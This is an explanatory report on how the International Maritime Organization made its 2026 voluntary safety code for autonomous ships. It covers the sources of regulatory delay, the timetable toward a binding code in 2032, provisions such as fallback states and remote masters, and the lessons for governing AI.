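# How international rules can keep pace with autonomous systems: the IMO's code for autonomous ships and its lessons for AI

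## Why do international rules fall behind technology, and how does the IMO make them?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency with 176 member states, makes rules for international shipping. In May 2026 it adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships, which can perform some or all of their functions by automation or remote control. The IMO began reviewing its treaties for such ships in 2017 and plans a binding code for 2032. Even if it meets that date, the first binding rules written for autonomous ships will come fifteen years after the review began.

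In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called this kind of gap the pacing problem: "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The problem is usually worse between states than within one. A parliament can pass a law and put it into effect, but states that want a common rule must negotiate it, then each formally consent to it (often by ratification, a government's confirmation that a treaty binds it), then write it into their own law. The technology keeps changing in the meantime, so some activities end up under rules made for older machines and others under no rules at all.

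The harm done by slow rulemaking depends on how long a rule takes to make and how quickly the technology changes. A five-year process is tolerable for equipment that changes every twenty years, but AI changes much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI systems that improve significantly from month to month with major legislation that takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One of its examples is rules that set developers' duties according to the computing power used to train a model. Developers can now also improve a model's results by using more computing power while it runs. A training threshold does not count this additional computing power, so it may miss models its drafters wanted to cover.

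In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert survey on the future of European AI policy, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. This is a forecast, however, and it doesn't show which parts of rule-making take the most time.

### Four delays

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other physical machines, splits the lag into observational, institutional and distributive parts. It proposes a measure for each: how late the reporting is, how long institutions take to respond, and how long society takes to adjust who gains and who loses. Treaty-making falls mostly under the institutional part, which for international rules breaks down further into four delays:

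1. The agenda delay runs until states agree to work on a subject at all.
2. The negotiation delay runs from that decision until they adopt a text.
3. The entry-into-force delay runs from adoption until the text binds.
4. The application delay runs from then until governments, inspectors and ships actually follow it.

The four delays need to be measured separately because they have different remedies. A quicker procedure for amending treaties shortens the entry-into-force delay but doesn't help with a subject that no state has raised. The delays also don't grow in proportion to one another. States adopted the IMO's founding convention at a conference in Geneva in March 1948, then took ten years to provide the 21 ratifications it needed. The organization first met in January 1959, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

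### The IMO and its treaties

The IMO looks after more than 50 treaties and agreements. The main one on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Its first version followed the sinking of the Titanic, and the current one dates from 1974. It has technical chapters on construction, fire protection, life-saving appliances, radio and navigation. MARPOL is the main treaty against pollution from ships, and covers oil, chemicals, sewage, garbage and exhaust gases. States adopted it in 1973 and modified it through a protocol in 1978, but it came into force only in 1983.

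All member states sit in the IMO Assembly, which meets every two years to approve the work programme and the budget. An elected Council supervises the work between Assembly meetings. Committees do most of the rule-making, above all the Maritime Safety Committee (MSC) and the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC). A number after a committee's name gives the session, so MSC 111 is the MSC's 111th session, in May 2026. Seven sub-committees, on subjects such as ship design, navigation and training, do the technical work. Every member state may attend all of these bodies. When the MSC amends SOLAS, it meets in an "expanded" form that also admits states that have joined SOLAS but not the IMO.

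The Nautical Institute's *The IMO* explains that each member state has one vote in the Assembly, whatever the size of the country or its fleet. Budget contributions depend mainly on the tonnage on a state's register, so the largest registries pay far more than a state with hardly any ships but have the same voting power.

### From proposal to rule

A new rule starts as a proposal for work. Under the IMO's *Organization and method of work of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2025), a non-governmental organization can submit a proposal only if a member state co-sponsors it. A group of committee and sub-committee chairs assesses the proposal before the committee meets. The committee then decides whether the subject falls within the IMO's mission, whether the proposers have shown a need and considered the people who run the ships, how urgent the matter is, and whether staff and meeting time allow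 it. An accepted proposal normally waits for the next two-year work period. The committee can act at once on an urgent matter only if delay would damage the IMO's ability to do its job.

Once the work begins, the committee sets policy and hands the drafting to sub-committees and working groups. Meeting time is scarce, partly by design. A session may have at most three working groups, because small delegations struggle to staff more and the groups meet without interpreters. The IMO's guidance is to take up large items, such as a new code, at every other session where appropriate, so that delegations have time to prepare. These limits are sensible protections for poorer states, but they add months to the work. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), for example, the working group on autonomous ships finished the voluntary code but ran out of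 time to discuss how states should collect experience with it, so the committee postponed that discussion until December 2026.

The committee considers a finished draft twice, first to approve it and then to adopt it. For example, at MSC 110 in 2025, it approved draft amendments to SOLAS to introduce a new radio system for exchanging data between ships and coastal authorities. The IMO circulated the text to governments that autumn. MSC 111 adopted it in May 2026, setting 1 July 2027 as the date the amendments count as accepted and 1 January 2028 as the date they enter into force. The gap between adoption and entry into force is more than nineteen months, even though this was a small change on which the committee broadly agreed.

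States consent to an adopted amendment through either explicit or tacit acceptance. Under explicit acceptance, the amendment takes effect only after enough states have formally accepted it. Under tacit acceptance, it takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. Most of the technical part of SOLAS uses tacit acceptance, so the committee could name its dates in advance.

The schedule for bringing rules into force adds a further delay. In IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), the MSC brought back a four-year cycle for new SOLAS requirements, so a rule that misses a deadline by a few months can take effect four years later. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's circular *SC No. 07 of 2025* (2025) lists amendments on the arrangements for pilots to board ships, which MSC 110 adopted in 2025. They take effect on 1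 January 2028, the same day as the radio amendments that the committee adopted a year later. The cycle is not rigid, since some fire-safety amendments came into force in January 2026, halfway between two of its dates. But it probably explains why several delegations at MSC 111 who thought 2032 unrealistic for the binding code on autonomous ships suggested 2036 instead.

The four delays can also overlap. For example, MSC 111 agreed that governments could voluntarily apply its amendments to the dangerous goods code from January 2027, a year before they become binding.

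### How a code becomes binding

Much of the technical detail in shipping law is in codes rather than treaties. A code is a rulebook that a committee adopts by resolution. It is only a recommendation unless a treaty chapter requires ships to comply with it.

The code for ships that carry industrial personnel (IP), such as workers on their way to offshore sites, became mandatory through a reference in the SOLAS treaty. The annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 105th session* include the draft code and a draft new SOLAS chapter XV "to make the IP Code mandatory". The reference also determines how the code can be changed. When MSC 111 amended the code in 2026, it used the amendment article of SOLAS, as it would for the treaty's own technical chapters. The codes on life-saving appliances, dangerous goods and high-speed craft are tied to SOLAS in the same way.

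This arrangement lets the IMO issue a code as a voluntary text, see how it works in use, and later make a revised version binding through a new chapter, which is the route it has chosen for autonomous ships. In a debate on new fuels at MSC 111, however, one view was that careless references in a treaty could make voluntary guidelines mandatory. The IMO's working methods also forbid committees to use "unified interpretations" (agreed readings of an existing rule) to bypass the normal process for making binding requirements. Guarding against both protects a state's right to know what it has consented to, but it also rules out some of the quickest ways to update a text.

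### Who applies the rules

The IMO has no power to enforce its rules, as it explains in *Conventions*. It also lacks the resources, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Ramps Up Campaign to Close Flag State "Enforcement Gap"* (2026). Governments have to put each rule into national law and then enforce it. Singapore does so through its merchant shipping regulations. In Britain, the amendments of January 2026 are now part of the national fire rules, according to *MGN 713 (M) Fire protection regulations*, a notice to shipowners.

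The first duty falls on the flag state, the country that registers a ship and certifies that it meets the standards. *Countdown how enforcement will work under the IMO NZF*, from the Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping, explains that the law of the sea obliges flag states to enforce international rules on their ships. *Compliance & Enforcement*, a guide from the North American marine environment association NAMEPA, says that flag states delegate much of the inspection work to classification societies, private bodies that survey ships against technical standards, often on a government's behalf. This matters for new technology because the surveyor who decides whether a novel system is safe enough may work for a classification society and not for the state named on the certificate.

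Flag states differ widely in how well they apply rules. IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination* cites casualty rates and port detentions as statistical evidence of a "highly significant difference" between states with experienced surveyors and states without them. A rule that binds every party from the same day can therefore take effect in practice years apart. Ships also stay in service for decades, and new construction requirements do not automatically apply to existing ships, which adds to the delay.

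Port states provide the second check, since they may inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. Under SOLAS, inspectors normally accept a ship's certificates, but if they have clear grounds to think that the ship does not match them, they must keep it from sailing until it can do so safely. Nine regional agreements coordinate these inspections. The system's founders saw it as a back-up to the flag state, and the IMO now calls it extremely effective. The IMO also audits governments, and MSC 111 sent the lessons from 11 mandatory audits, completed from 2022 to 2024, to a sub-committee for study. Since 1997, governments have also had to tell the MSC how they train and certify crews, and the committee judges whether they meet the treaty on seafarer training.

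### Why autonomous ships are a useful test for AI

People who design institutions for AI already look to other fields for models. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, draws on multilateral governance in other sectors. Many such comparisons involve a different kind of technology, but autonomous ships are themselves AI-enabled systems. In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the IMO presents its code as a way to bring "AI-enabled and remotely operated commercial ships" safely into world shipping. The IMO has taken this safety code from a first review to adoption, and it has left dated public records of the steps, including the deadlines it missed.

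For the binding code, though, only the agenda delay is over. States are still negotiating the text, and it will not enter into force or be applied until the 2030s, so evidence on those stages has to come from older shipping rules.

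## How did the IMO get from a review of old rules to a code for autonomous ships?

The Maritime Safety Committee put autonomous ships on its agenda in June 2017, at MSC 98. Nine governments, including those of Norway, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, proposed that the committee find out how far its existing treaties already let such ships operate. The proposal did not commit the committee to writing new rules. The committee accepted the proposal at the same session and hoped to finish the review in 2020, but the work had to wait for the next two-year work period and only began at MSC 99, in May 2018.

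The IMO called this review a regulatory scoping exercise. Autonomous ships also raise legal questions beyond safety, so two other committees ran their own exercises. The Legal Committee reviewed the treaties on subjects such as liability and wreck removal, and the Facilitation Committee reviewed the treaty on port formalities. All three committees began in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026).

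### How the review worked

The safety committee first had to agree on what it was testing the treaties against. An autonomous ship might be a crewed ferry that docks itself or an empty hull that someone steers from an office, and the same rule can suit one and make no sense for the other. The committee therefore defined four degrees of autonomy:

1. At degree one, seafarers on board operate the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support. Some functions may at times run unsupervised, but the crew can take over.
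2. At degree two, people in another location control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
3. At degree three, people in another location control the ship and no seafarers are on board.
4. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

Governments then volunteered to take particular treaties and went through them provision by provision, asking the same question for each degree. The first step was to sort the provision into one of four classes:

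- It applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- It applies, does not prevent them from operating, and needs no action.
- It applies and does not prevent them from operating, but may need amending or clarifying, or may contain a gap.
- It does not apply to them at all.

Other governments and accredited organizations could comment on the results. In the second step, the reviewers looked for the best way to address their findings. They could rely on an agreed interpretation or on an "equivalence", a clause that lets a flag state accept a different arrangement if it is as safe as the prescribed one. They could also recommend amending the treaty or writing a new instrument, or conclude that none of these was needed. They had to consider the technology, how ships operate and the people who run them.

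The treaty on seafarer training (STCW), for example, has an article that limits it to seafarers "serving on board" seagoing ships. On a degree-one ship the officers are aboard, so the article works as it always has. On a degree-two ship the treaty covers the seafarers aboard but not the operator steering from ashore. A degree-three ship has nobody on board, so the treaty sets no training standard for anyone, although a person is still navigating. The third class was needed because the article doesn't prohibit remote control at any degree, so a review limited to prohibitions would have missed these gaps.

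The second step is harder. Governments could agree to read "on board" as including a remote operations centre, which would be quick but would stretch the meaning of the words a long way. They could also amend the article or write separate standards for remote operators in a new instrument. The IMO was still working on this problem in 2026.

The degrees of autonomy did not last as well as the method. The first three depend on where the people are, while the fourth depends on whether software makes the decisions and leaves open whether anyone is aboard. According to IMO's report on MSC 105, when drafting began in 2022, one delegation argued that the committee had devised the degrees for the review alone, that they concerned only manning, and that they were unsuitable for technical rules. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), by the classification society DNV, explains that the finished code applies to individual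 functions that are autonomous or remotely controlled, even when a crew is on board to do other work.

### What the review found

The pandemic moved the committee's May 2020 session to November, and the safety review ended at MSC 103 in May 2021. The committee issued the outcome as a circular, MSC.1/Circ.1638. Its high-priority questions cut across several treaties:

- What counts as an autonomous ship, and should the degrees of autonomy be redefined?
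- What do "master", "crew" and "responsible person" mean when some or all of these people are ashore?
- What must a remote control station be able to do?
- Is a remote operator a seafarer?

The question about the master affects many rules because shipping treaties give the master personal duties, such as helping people in distress, and were written for a master who is on the ship. If nobody is aboard, either the master is somewhere else or the ship has no master, and many provisions would then apply to no one. The reviewers also found more practical gaps. Existing rules require manual controls and bridge alarms, and they depend on someone being aboard to fight a fire, secure cargo, keep watch or consult the documents that a ship must carry.

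The Legal Committee completed its own review in 2021 and concluded that its treaties could accommodate autonomous ships without major changes or a new instrument, though some would need interpretations or amendments. The Facilitation Committee's working group also finished its review, which the committee was due to approve in May 2022.

The safety committee preferred a single new instrument to amending its treaties one by one, because the same gaps ran through several treaties and separate amendments might have given different answers to the same question. When IMO announced the outcome in 2021, it suggested a code for maritime autonomous surface ships (a "MASS Code") that would contain goals, functional requirements (what a system has to be able to do) and detailed regulations, and be suitable for all four degrees of autonomy. The committee did not start drafting then, but invited governments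 to propose a way forward at a later session.

### A voluntary code first

At MSC 104, the committee put a goal-based instrument on its agenda for 2022 and 2023, with 2025 as the target year for completing it. According to IMO, the committee also agreed then that the ultimate aim was a mandatory instrument. Its later choice of a voluntary code was therefore a decision about how to reach that aim.

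The committee made that choice at MSC 105 in April 2022. Some delegations wanted guidelines first, as a stopgap until a binding code was ready. Others preferred to write a binding instrument from the start. They added that any voluntary text should at least take the form of a code, with a clear purpose, goals and functional requirements, so that it would be easier to make binding later. The committee decided to write a voluntary goal-based code before a mandatory one. It limited the first version to cargo ships, despite the view that the work should cover every ship that operates autonomously, and left detailed rules for passenger ships for later.

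A voluntary first stage made sense because governments had little evidence to support binding rules for the world's cargo fleet. At MSC 105, the committee had general results from 28 commercial voyages by Russian-flagged ships with autonomous navigation systems, and reports on trials aboard one Chinese and one French ship. The disadvantage of starting with a voluntary stage is that states have to negotiate much of the same text twice.

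Drafting started slowly. Japan, Norway, South Korea, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates were among the governments that had submitted outlines or principles, and the working group couldn't agree which document to use as a base. The committee passed them all to a correspondence group, which works between sessions, led by Charles McHardy of the Marshall Islands. Its written report was due more than a year later, at MSC 107 in mid-2023. The committee allowed the group to meet virtually because exchanging written responses on such a complex subject would be very difficult without these meetings.

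The questions that involved several treaties also concerned more than one committee, so the safety, legal and facilitation committees planned a joint working group on them, to meet remotely for three days in September 2022. The Legal Committee had stressed that the group would not supervise anyone's work. By 2023 the group had agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who might not need to be on board. This answered one of the main questions from the review, which had ended two years earlier.

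Some governments doubted that the IMO could settle the matter through its own rules. Argentina argued at MSC 105 that the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea does not contemplate ships at degrees three and four of autonomy, so such ships would need a coastal state's consent to enter its waters. It also wanted the new instrument to deal first with lower degrees of autonomy, but the committee did not adopt that order.

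### How the dates moved

The committee approved its first road map at MSC 105 and called it a "living document" that might need regular updating. It then changed the main dates twice, both times in 2024.

| Session | Voluntary code to be adopted | Binding code to enter into force | Reason or comment at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSC 105, April 2022 | 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Leaves only a short period to gain experience |
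| MSC 108, May 2024 | May 2025 | 1 January 2032 | More work needed to finalize the code |
| MSC 109, December 2024 | May 2026 | 1 January 2032 | Remaining work on the code |
| MSC 110, June 2025 | May 2026 | 1 January 2032 at the earliest | 18 chapters finished, human element outstanding |
| MSC 111, May 2026 | Adopted | 1 January 2032 at the earliest | Ambitious, and may need revisiting |

The first plan was to adopt the code in the second half of 2024, which would have left states little more than three years to try it out, turn it into a binding text, adopt that text and bring it into force. According to IMO, the working group agreed to work towards 2028 "despite the short period for gaining experience".

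At MSC 108 the committee delayed the voluntary code by less than a year but the binding one by four years. The trade news site Marine Link attributed the new road map to the amount of work still needed to finalize the code, which explains the first delay better than the second. 2028 and 2032 are consecutive dates in the four-year SOLAS cycle, so once the committee could no longer meet the first, it probably had no reason to aim for anything before the second. IMO slides describe 1 January 2032 as the earliest possible date.

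The new plan left some spare time between adopting the voluntary code in May 2025 and starting to draft the binding one in 2028. Seven months later, MSC 109 used up part of it. By then the working group had finished the chapters on risk assessment, connectivity, and search and rescue, according to Marine Link's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*. Because work remained, the committee postponed adoption of the voluntary code by another year, to May 2026. It also postponed the framework for the experience-building phase, in which states will apply the code and report what they learn, from the first half of 2026 to December 2026. It did not change the 2028 and 2032 dates.

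The second revision therefore shortened the experience period by a year. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. If work on the binding text begins at the start of 2028, states will have applied the voluntary code for eighteen months, at least the first five of them without a common reporting framework. In 2022 the committee accepted a short trial period so that the binding code could come early. The binding code has since been delayed, but the period before drafting is still short, although states can continue to collect experience while they draft.

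### Finishing the text

DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)* (2025) reports that the committee had settled 18 chapters by the end of MSC 110 in June 2025, and that the main one left was on the human element. The chapters about people took longer to settle than several of those about machines. A working group met between sessions, from 29 September to 3 October 2025, to work on them. It finished the chapter on crew training except for how the training treaty should apply to remote operators.

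MSC 111 took up the old question about the words "serving on board" in May 2026. The draft allowed a government to designate a remote operations centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge and as part of its machinery space. According to IMO's report, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of such centres to decide this. The working group kept the provision, along with another that lets a government take the training treaty's standards into account for jobs in the centre. Neither provision specifies what a remote operator must be able to do. The committee agreed to address that in three steps: general provisions in the voluntary code, guidance during the experience-building phase, and mandatory standards later.

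Much of the other work at MSC 111 was editing. The chair and the IMO's staff had gone through the draft for inconsistent terms, and an expert had checked part of it against the IMO's guidelines for goal-based rules. Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies had submitted their own consistency review. The code also still needed certificate forms. The draft presented at MSC 110 had none, so China wrote a set, and the classification societies and the United Kingdom proposed changes to it.

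Delegations generally supported adopting the code at that session, though several had reservations. The Cook Islands doubted that the draft gave enough weight to the human element, and asked how the IMO would secure a fair transition to other jobs for the many seafarers from developing countries. Another view was that many developing countries lacked the technical experts and institutions to oversee such ships. One state wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly strict liability (liability without fault) for the more autonomous ships. It also reiterated its right to regulate their entry into its waters.

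Those who wanted to finish argued that the draft was mature and that substantial new matters should wait for the experience-building phase. The committee did this with a Saudi proposal on how people and automation interact, adding it to the list of documents for that phase. Postponing such questions helped the committee keep to its date, but the second stage now starts with questions left over from the first. The committee adopted the code as resolution MSC.595(111).

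### The plan to 2032

The next session, MSC 112, meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so the experience-building phase still had no agreed framework in early December. The committee has agreed in principle to set up the working group on autonomous ships again for that session. The group is due to produce the framework, a reporting template, specifications for a data repository, and detailed requests to the IMO bodies that will review the voluntary code.

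The last of these tasks may be the largest. MSC 110 had noted that the specialist sub-committees would be asked to review the code only after it was adopted. IMO's report on MSC 111 names six of the seven, all except the one on pollution. The working group at MSC 111 did not have time to write the requests, so the sub-committees on subjects such as ship construction, fire safety and navigation will first examine the text when ships are already using it. This was a reasonable way to get a voluntary code out sooner, but it leaves a lot of technical checking to do before 2030.

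The remaining steps, as IMO (2026) lists them, are:

- 2028: develop the binding code from the voluntary one, using the results of the experience-building phase and the sub-committees' review, and consider a new SOLAS chapter to make it mandatory.
- By 1 July 2030: adopt the binding code.
- 1 January 2032: the binding code enters into force.

MSC 111 also moved the target year for completing the whole project from 2025 to 2030. Some delegations preferred 2036 for entry into force, but the working group agreed to keep working towards adoption in 2030. It conceded that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious and that the target might need revisiting. DNV notes that the committee may adopt the binding code before the experience-building phase is complete. That would help meet the 2030 target but weaken the reason for having a voluntary stage. One view at MSC 111 was that the target should not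 take precedence over the quality of the rules.

The IMO's legal and facilitation committees, as well as its safety committee, are responsible for parts of the law on autonomous ships. Each of the two has its own road map, which it revised in 2026 after the safety committee had changed its dates. The binding code could therefore be ready while questions in other treaties are still open.

### Where the time went

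The binding code is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, about 175 months after MSC 98 met in June 2017. The safety review took 47 of those months, including 11 before it started. Drafting of the voluntary code began at MSC 105, 11 months after the review ended, and took 49 months. The plan allows about 50 months for gaining experience and writing the binding code, and 18 for bringing it into force.

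The wait between adoption and entry into force is the only stage that a faster acceptance procedure can shorten, and it makes up about a tenth of the total time. If the binding code took effect on the day of its adoption, it would do so in July 2030 instead of January 2032. The four-year cycle probably added more time than that, by turning a delay in drafting into a four-year postponement.

The drafting took so long partly because the MSC met only seven times from April 2022 to May 2026, usually for one to two weeks, and always had many other subjects to cover. MSC 111, for example, had 22 agenda items. Working groups added some weeks between sessions. A text that isn't ready at the end of a session has to wait for the next one, which may be almost a year away. The 2025 working group finished most of the human-element chapters in early October, but the committee could not adopt them until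 late May 2026.

The subject was also hard. The official reason for both postponements was that more work remained, which is too general to show how much each cause contributed, but the order in which the chapters were finished gives some indication. The working group had agreed on risk assessment and connectivity by the end of 2024. Agreement on how existing training rules relate to remote operators took until 2026, and even then the committee left the binding standards for later. The disputes that took longer were about responsibility and jobs, and more trials at sea would not have settled all of them.

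It is harder to judge whether the review was worth four years. Its most important findings, on the master, the crew and the remote operator, were probably foreseeable in 2018, and governments didn't begin to negotiate how to address them until 2022. A shorter review of the three treaties most affected, on ship safety, collisions and training, might have reached the same recommendation a year or two earlier. But the longer review gave governments a list of which provisions obstruct autonomous ships and which do not, and they will need it when they draft the new SOLAS chapter. The legal review also spared the IMO some work by finding that the liability treaties needed no new instrument.

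The delay has probably done little harm so far because, according to the IMO, only a limited number of ships are crewless or remotely operated, though a growing number are in successful trials. The same timetable would do much more harm if a technology were already in wide use when the review began.

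## What does the code require, and what does it leave unsettled?

This section describes the adopted code, which is public as an annex to the committee's report on MSC 111. Its numbering and wording differ in places from the last draft (MSC 111/5/3). IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* has 24 chapters in three parts. Part I gives the purpose, scope and definitions. Part II contains principles for every autonomous ship on matters such as certificates, risk assessment, software and staffing. Part III covers individual functions, including navigation, connectivity, fire safety and rescue. For each function, it sets a goal and functional requirements, often with "expected performances" that show how a ship can meet them. The flag state may waive Part III chapters that a particular ship doesn't need. The IMO calls the whole code goal-based, although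 the working group that finished it described Parts I and II as prescriptive.

Because the code is voluntary, its provisions use "should" rather than "shall". They bind a shipowner only if a flag state decides to apply them.

### Which ships it covers

The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS and the remote operations centres that serve them. The U.S. Coast Guard describes these ships as those of 500 gross tonnage or more. The code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

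A ship must meet two conditions to count as autonomous under the code. First, the preamble requires that autonomous or remote technology augment or replace work the crew would otherwise do in controlling the ship. An ordinary autopilot could arguably meet this condition, so the second probably matters more. The flag state must consider compliance with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. In practice, the flag state decides which ships need the code.

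The code applies to each function separately, so on a fully crewed ship whose navigation system chooses its own course, it covers only the navigation. The four degrees of autonomy from the IMO's earlier review therefore do not appear in the text, although Morgan (2026) reported in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain, that the code covers all four. Owners instead describe "modes of operation," stating which functions are autonomous or remote in each phase of a voyage, who or what supervises them, and from where.

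The code supplements SOLAS, so an autonomous ship still needs its SOLAS certificates. If the ship meets a SOLAS rule by other means under the code, the flag state records an exemption or equivalent arrangement on those certificates. The standard throughout is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The code doesn't express this as a number, such as an accident rate, so the flag state and the applicant have to agree on the criteria for each ship.

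### One ship through approval

A small container ship, for example, might run between two neighbouring countries with nobody aboard. Software would navigate it on the open sea, and operators in a centre ashore would steer it in and out of port.

The applicant, usually the owner or the shipyard, starts with a "concept of operations", a document that describes the ship, its tasks and the people involved. The most important part is the operational envelope, the limits within which the ship as a whole can operate safely. For the container ship, these might include its route, the areas with a satellite signal, and the highest waves and poorest visibility it can handle. The IMO's template also suggests a limit on traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Each autonomous system has its own limits, called its operational design domain, and must be able to detect when it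 is outside them.

The applicant and the flag state then go through five steps, some of which can overlap:

1. In preliminary design, the applicant submits the concept, a first risk assessment and a proposed basis for approval.
2. For preliminary approval, it adds a full risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and machines, a list of every rule from which the ship would deviate, and a test plan.
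3. It tests the ship and its systems.
4. For final approval, it shows that the results meet the agreed criteria and explains why the design is as safe as a conventional one.
5. In operation, the flag state may impose conditions, and any change to the concept reopens the affected part of the risk assessment.

A flag state may also accept a different process. This flexibility suits a technology that is still developing, but it means two governments could examine the same design in very different ways.

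The risk assessment has to cover both single failures and events that affect several systems at once. On the container ship, heavy rain might impair the cameras and the satellite link together. The safeguards should mostly be independent of one another, and there should be more of them where the risk is higher. The code refers to several recognized assessment methods but sets no maximum probability of failure.

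The code's design provisions require backup systems, as well as data logs that are kept for at least 30 days and are detailed enough to reconstruct the automated systems' decisions. The software must be "transparent and explainable" for all its decision-making. That standard is demanding for navigation software based on machine learning, because its developers often cannot fully explain a particular output. The code also has no test of what counts as a sufficient explanation. The provision on bias is a single sentence stating that developers should prevent it. Surveyors will need more detailed standards to apply these principles. The footnotes list some, mainly on software quality and functional safety.

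The connectivity chapter similarly sets no minimum bandwidth or maximum delay. It requires the link to be adequate for safe operation and to keep its capacity after any single failure. If capacity does fall, the most important data must take priority. IMO's report on MSC 111 records one view that the code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity, and that an analysis of network capacity and an oversight mechanism like the one for the global distress system were needed. The concern is reasonable because many autonomous ships could come to depend on the same satellite network, and approving ships one at a time would not reveal that.

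Simulation may support full-scale tests but cannot replace them, so the ship has to sail before the evidence is complete. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate for a set area and period once the applicant has tested the individual systems. At MSC 111, some delegates were still unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue this certificate. The adopted text assigns the task to the "Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state's government. The text does not specify whether a coastal state must consent to tests in its waters.

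If the ship passes, it receives a MASS Safety Certificate. The attached record lists the ship's limits, its planned responses to failure and the remote operations centres approved to control it. Surveyors return every year and after major changes, including software updates that may affect a system's security or stability. The certificate lapses if the ship moves to another flag.

### The remote operations centre

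The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The ship's flag state, or a classification society acting for it, issues the certificate, so a company that controls ships under three flags from one room has to satisfy three governments. The company must show that the room is secure, the staff are qualified and the records are tamper-proof. Only one location may control the ship at a time, and both the centre and the ship must show which location has control. A specialist company may run the centre for the shipowner under its own safety management system.

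The centre could be in a country with no other connection to the ship. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* shows that the group had this case on its agenda. The adopted code requires only that the location be suitable and not affect control of the ship, and it gives the host country no part in certification. A flag state has authority over its ships wherever they sail, but a centre in another country is under that country's law. The flag state would probably need the operator's consent or the host government's help to inspect the centre or enforce flag-state rules there.

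### When a link or system fails

Suppose that the container ship's main satellite link fails in the middle of a voyage. The code distinguishes three levels of trouble:

1. If a second link keeps the ship within its operational envelope, it can continue in a "degraded state".
2. If the ship leaves its envelope, it must enter a predefined "fallback state". It might slow down, hold its position or anchor, and its machinery must be able to do this without the link.
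3. If the ship cannot reach a fallback state or stay in one, the owner's contingency plan applies.

The applicant must assess the fallback states in advance and show that they keep the situation from getting worse. Stopping may be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy channel, so a ship may need several independent fallbacks. Because attackers could take over the centre, the code also calls for a separate mechanism to cut it off if that happens. The ship then enters a fallback state, or another location takes control.

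### The master ashore

The code adopts the joint working group's principle that a ship must have a human master, who may be ashore. The master is responsible for the ship at all times, in every mode of operation, and must have the means to intervene when necessary. The controls for overriding the navigation system must be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system. The master also approves the voyage plan, even if software wrote it, and must have access to all alerts. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

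The ship's design must allow the master to intervene, which Morgan calls "a hard condition, not a general aspiration". But a master ashore cannot intervene if the link to the ship fails, and the ship's safety then depends on how well its designers foresaw the problem.

Under the code, the master should be aboard if there are "crew or persons on board", so command from ashore is mainly for ships with no one aboard. The code also calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew, safe accommodation for survivors and a way for them to talk to the centre, so that a master ashore can still help people in distress. But once survivors are aboard, having a master ashore conflicts with the rule. The drafters presumably did not intend the rule to cover survivors, since they list people in distress among "third parties", but it contains no exception for them.

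### One master and several ships

A remote operations centre will probably save more money if the same people can look after several ships. According to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*, the joint group agreed in April 2023 that one master may be responsible for several ships at once "under certain conditions". It asked the committees to work out those conditions.

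The adopted code does not contain a list of them. It limits each ship to one master at a time, but it does not limit the number of ships per master. It does, however, regulate centres that operate several ships:

- Each ship needs its own document setting the minimum staff, and each flag state involved must approve a joint plan for the centre's watches.
- Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original approval.
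- The screens must be able to sort alerts by ship, and operators must be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation.
- In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until it is over.

The last point is the most restrictive. A master with three ships could deal with an emergency on one of them only if someone else was ready to take over the other two, and a storm or network failure could affect all three at once. Flag states will have to decide how many spare staff are enough, and stricter states may lose business to more lenient ones. MSC 111 also decided that, for now, the code needed no separate provisions on how masters delegate their tasks.

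### Does required oversight contradict autonomy?

*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) is one of the first legal assessments of the code and is based on its last draft. Shani Friedman, a specialist in the law of the sea at the University of Haifa, points out that the code defines autonomous functions as those that work without human intervention, yet requires human oversight and control. She doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under these rules, and thinks the requirement for minimum safe manning is a further reason for doubt.

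The adopted wording partly resolves this. "Autonomous" describes equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". This definition is compatible with the duty of oversight, because a system can steer by itself under those conditions while a person watches and can stop it. Remote operators can also satisfy the minimum manning rule, so it doesn't require anyone to be aboard.

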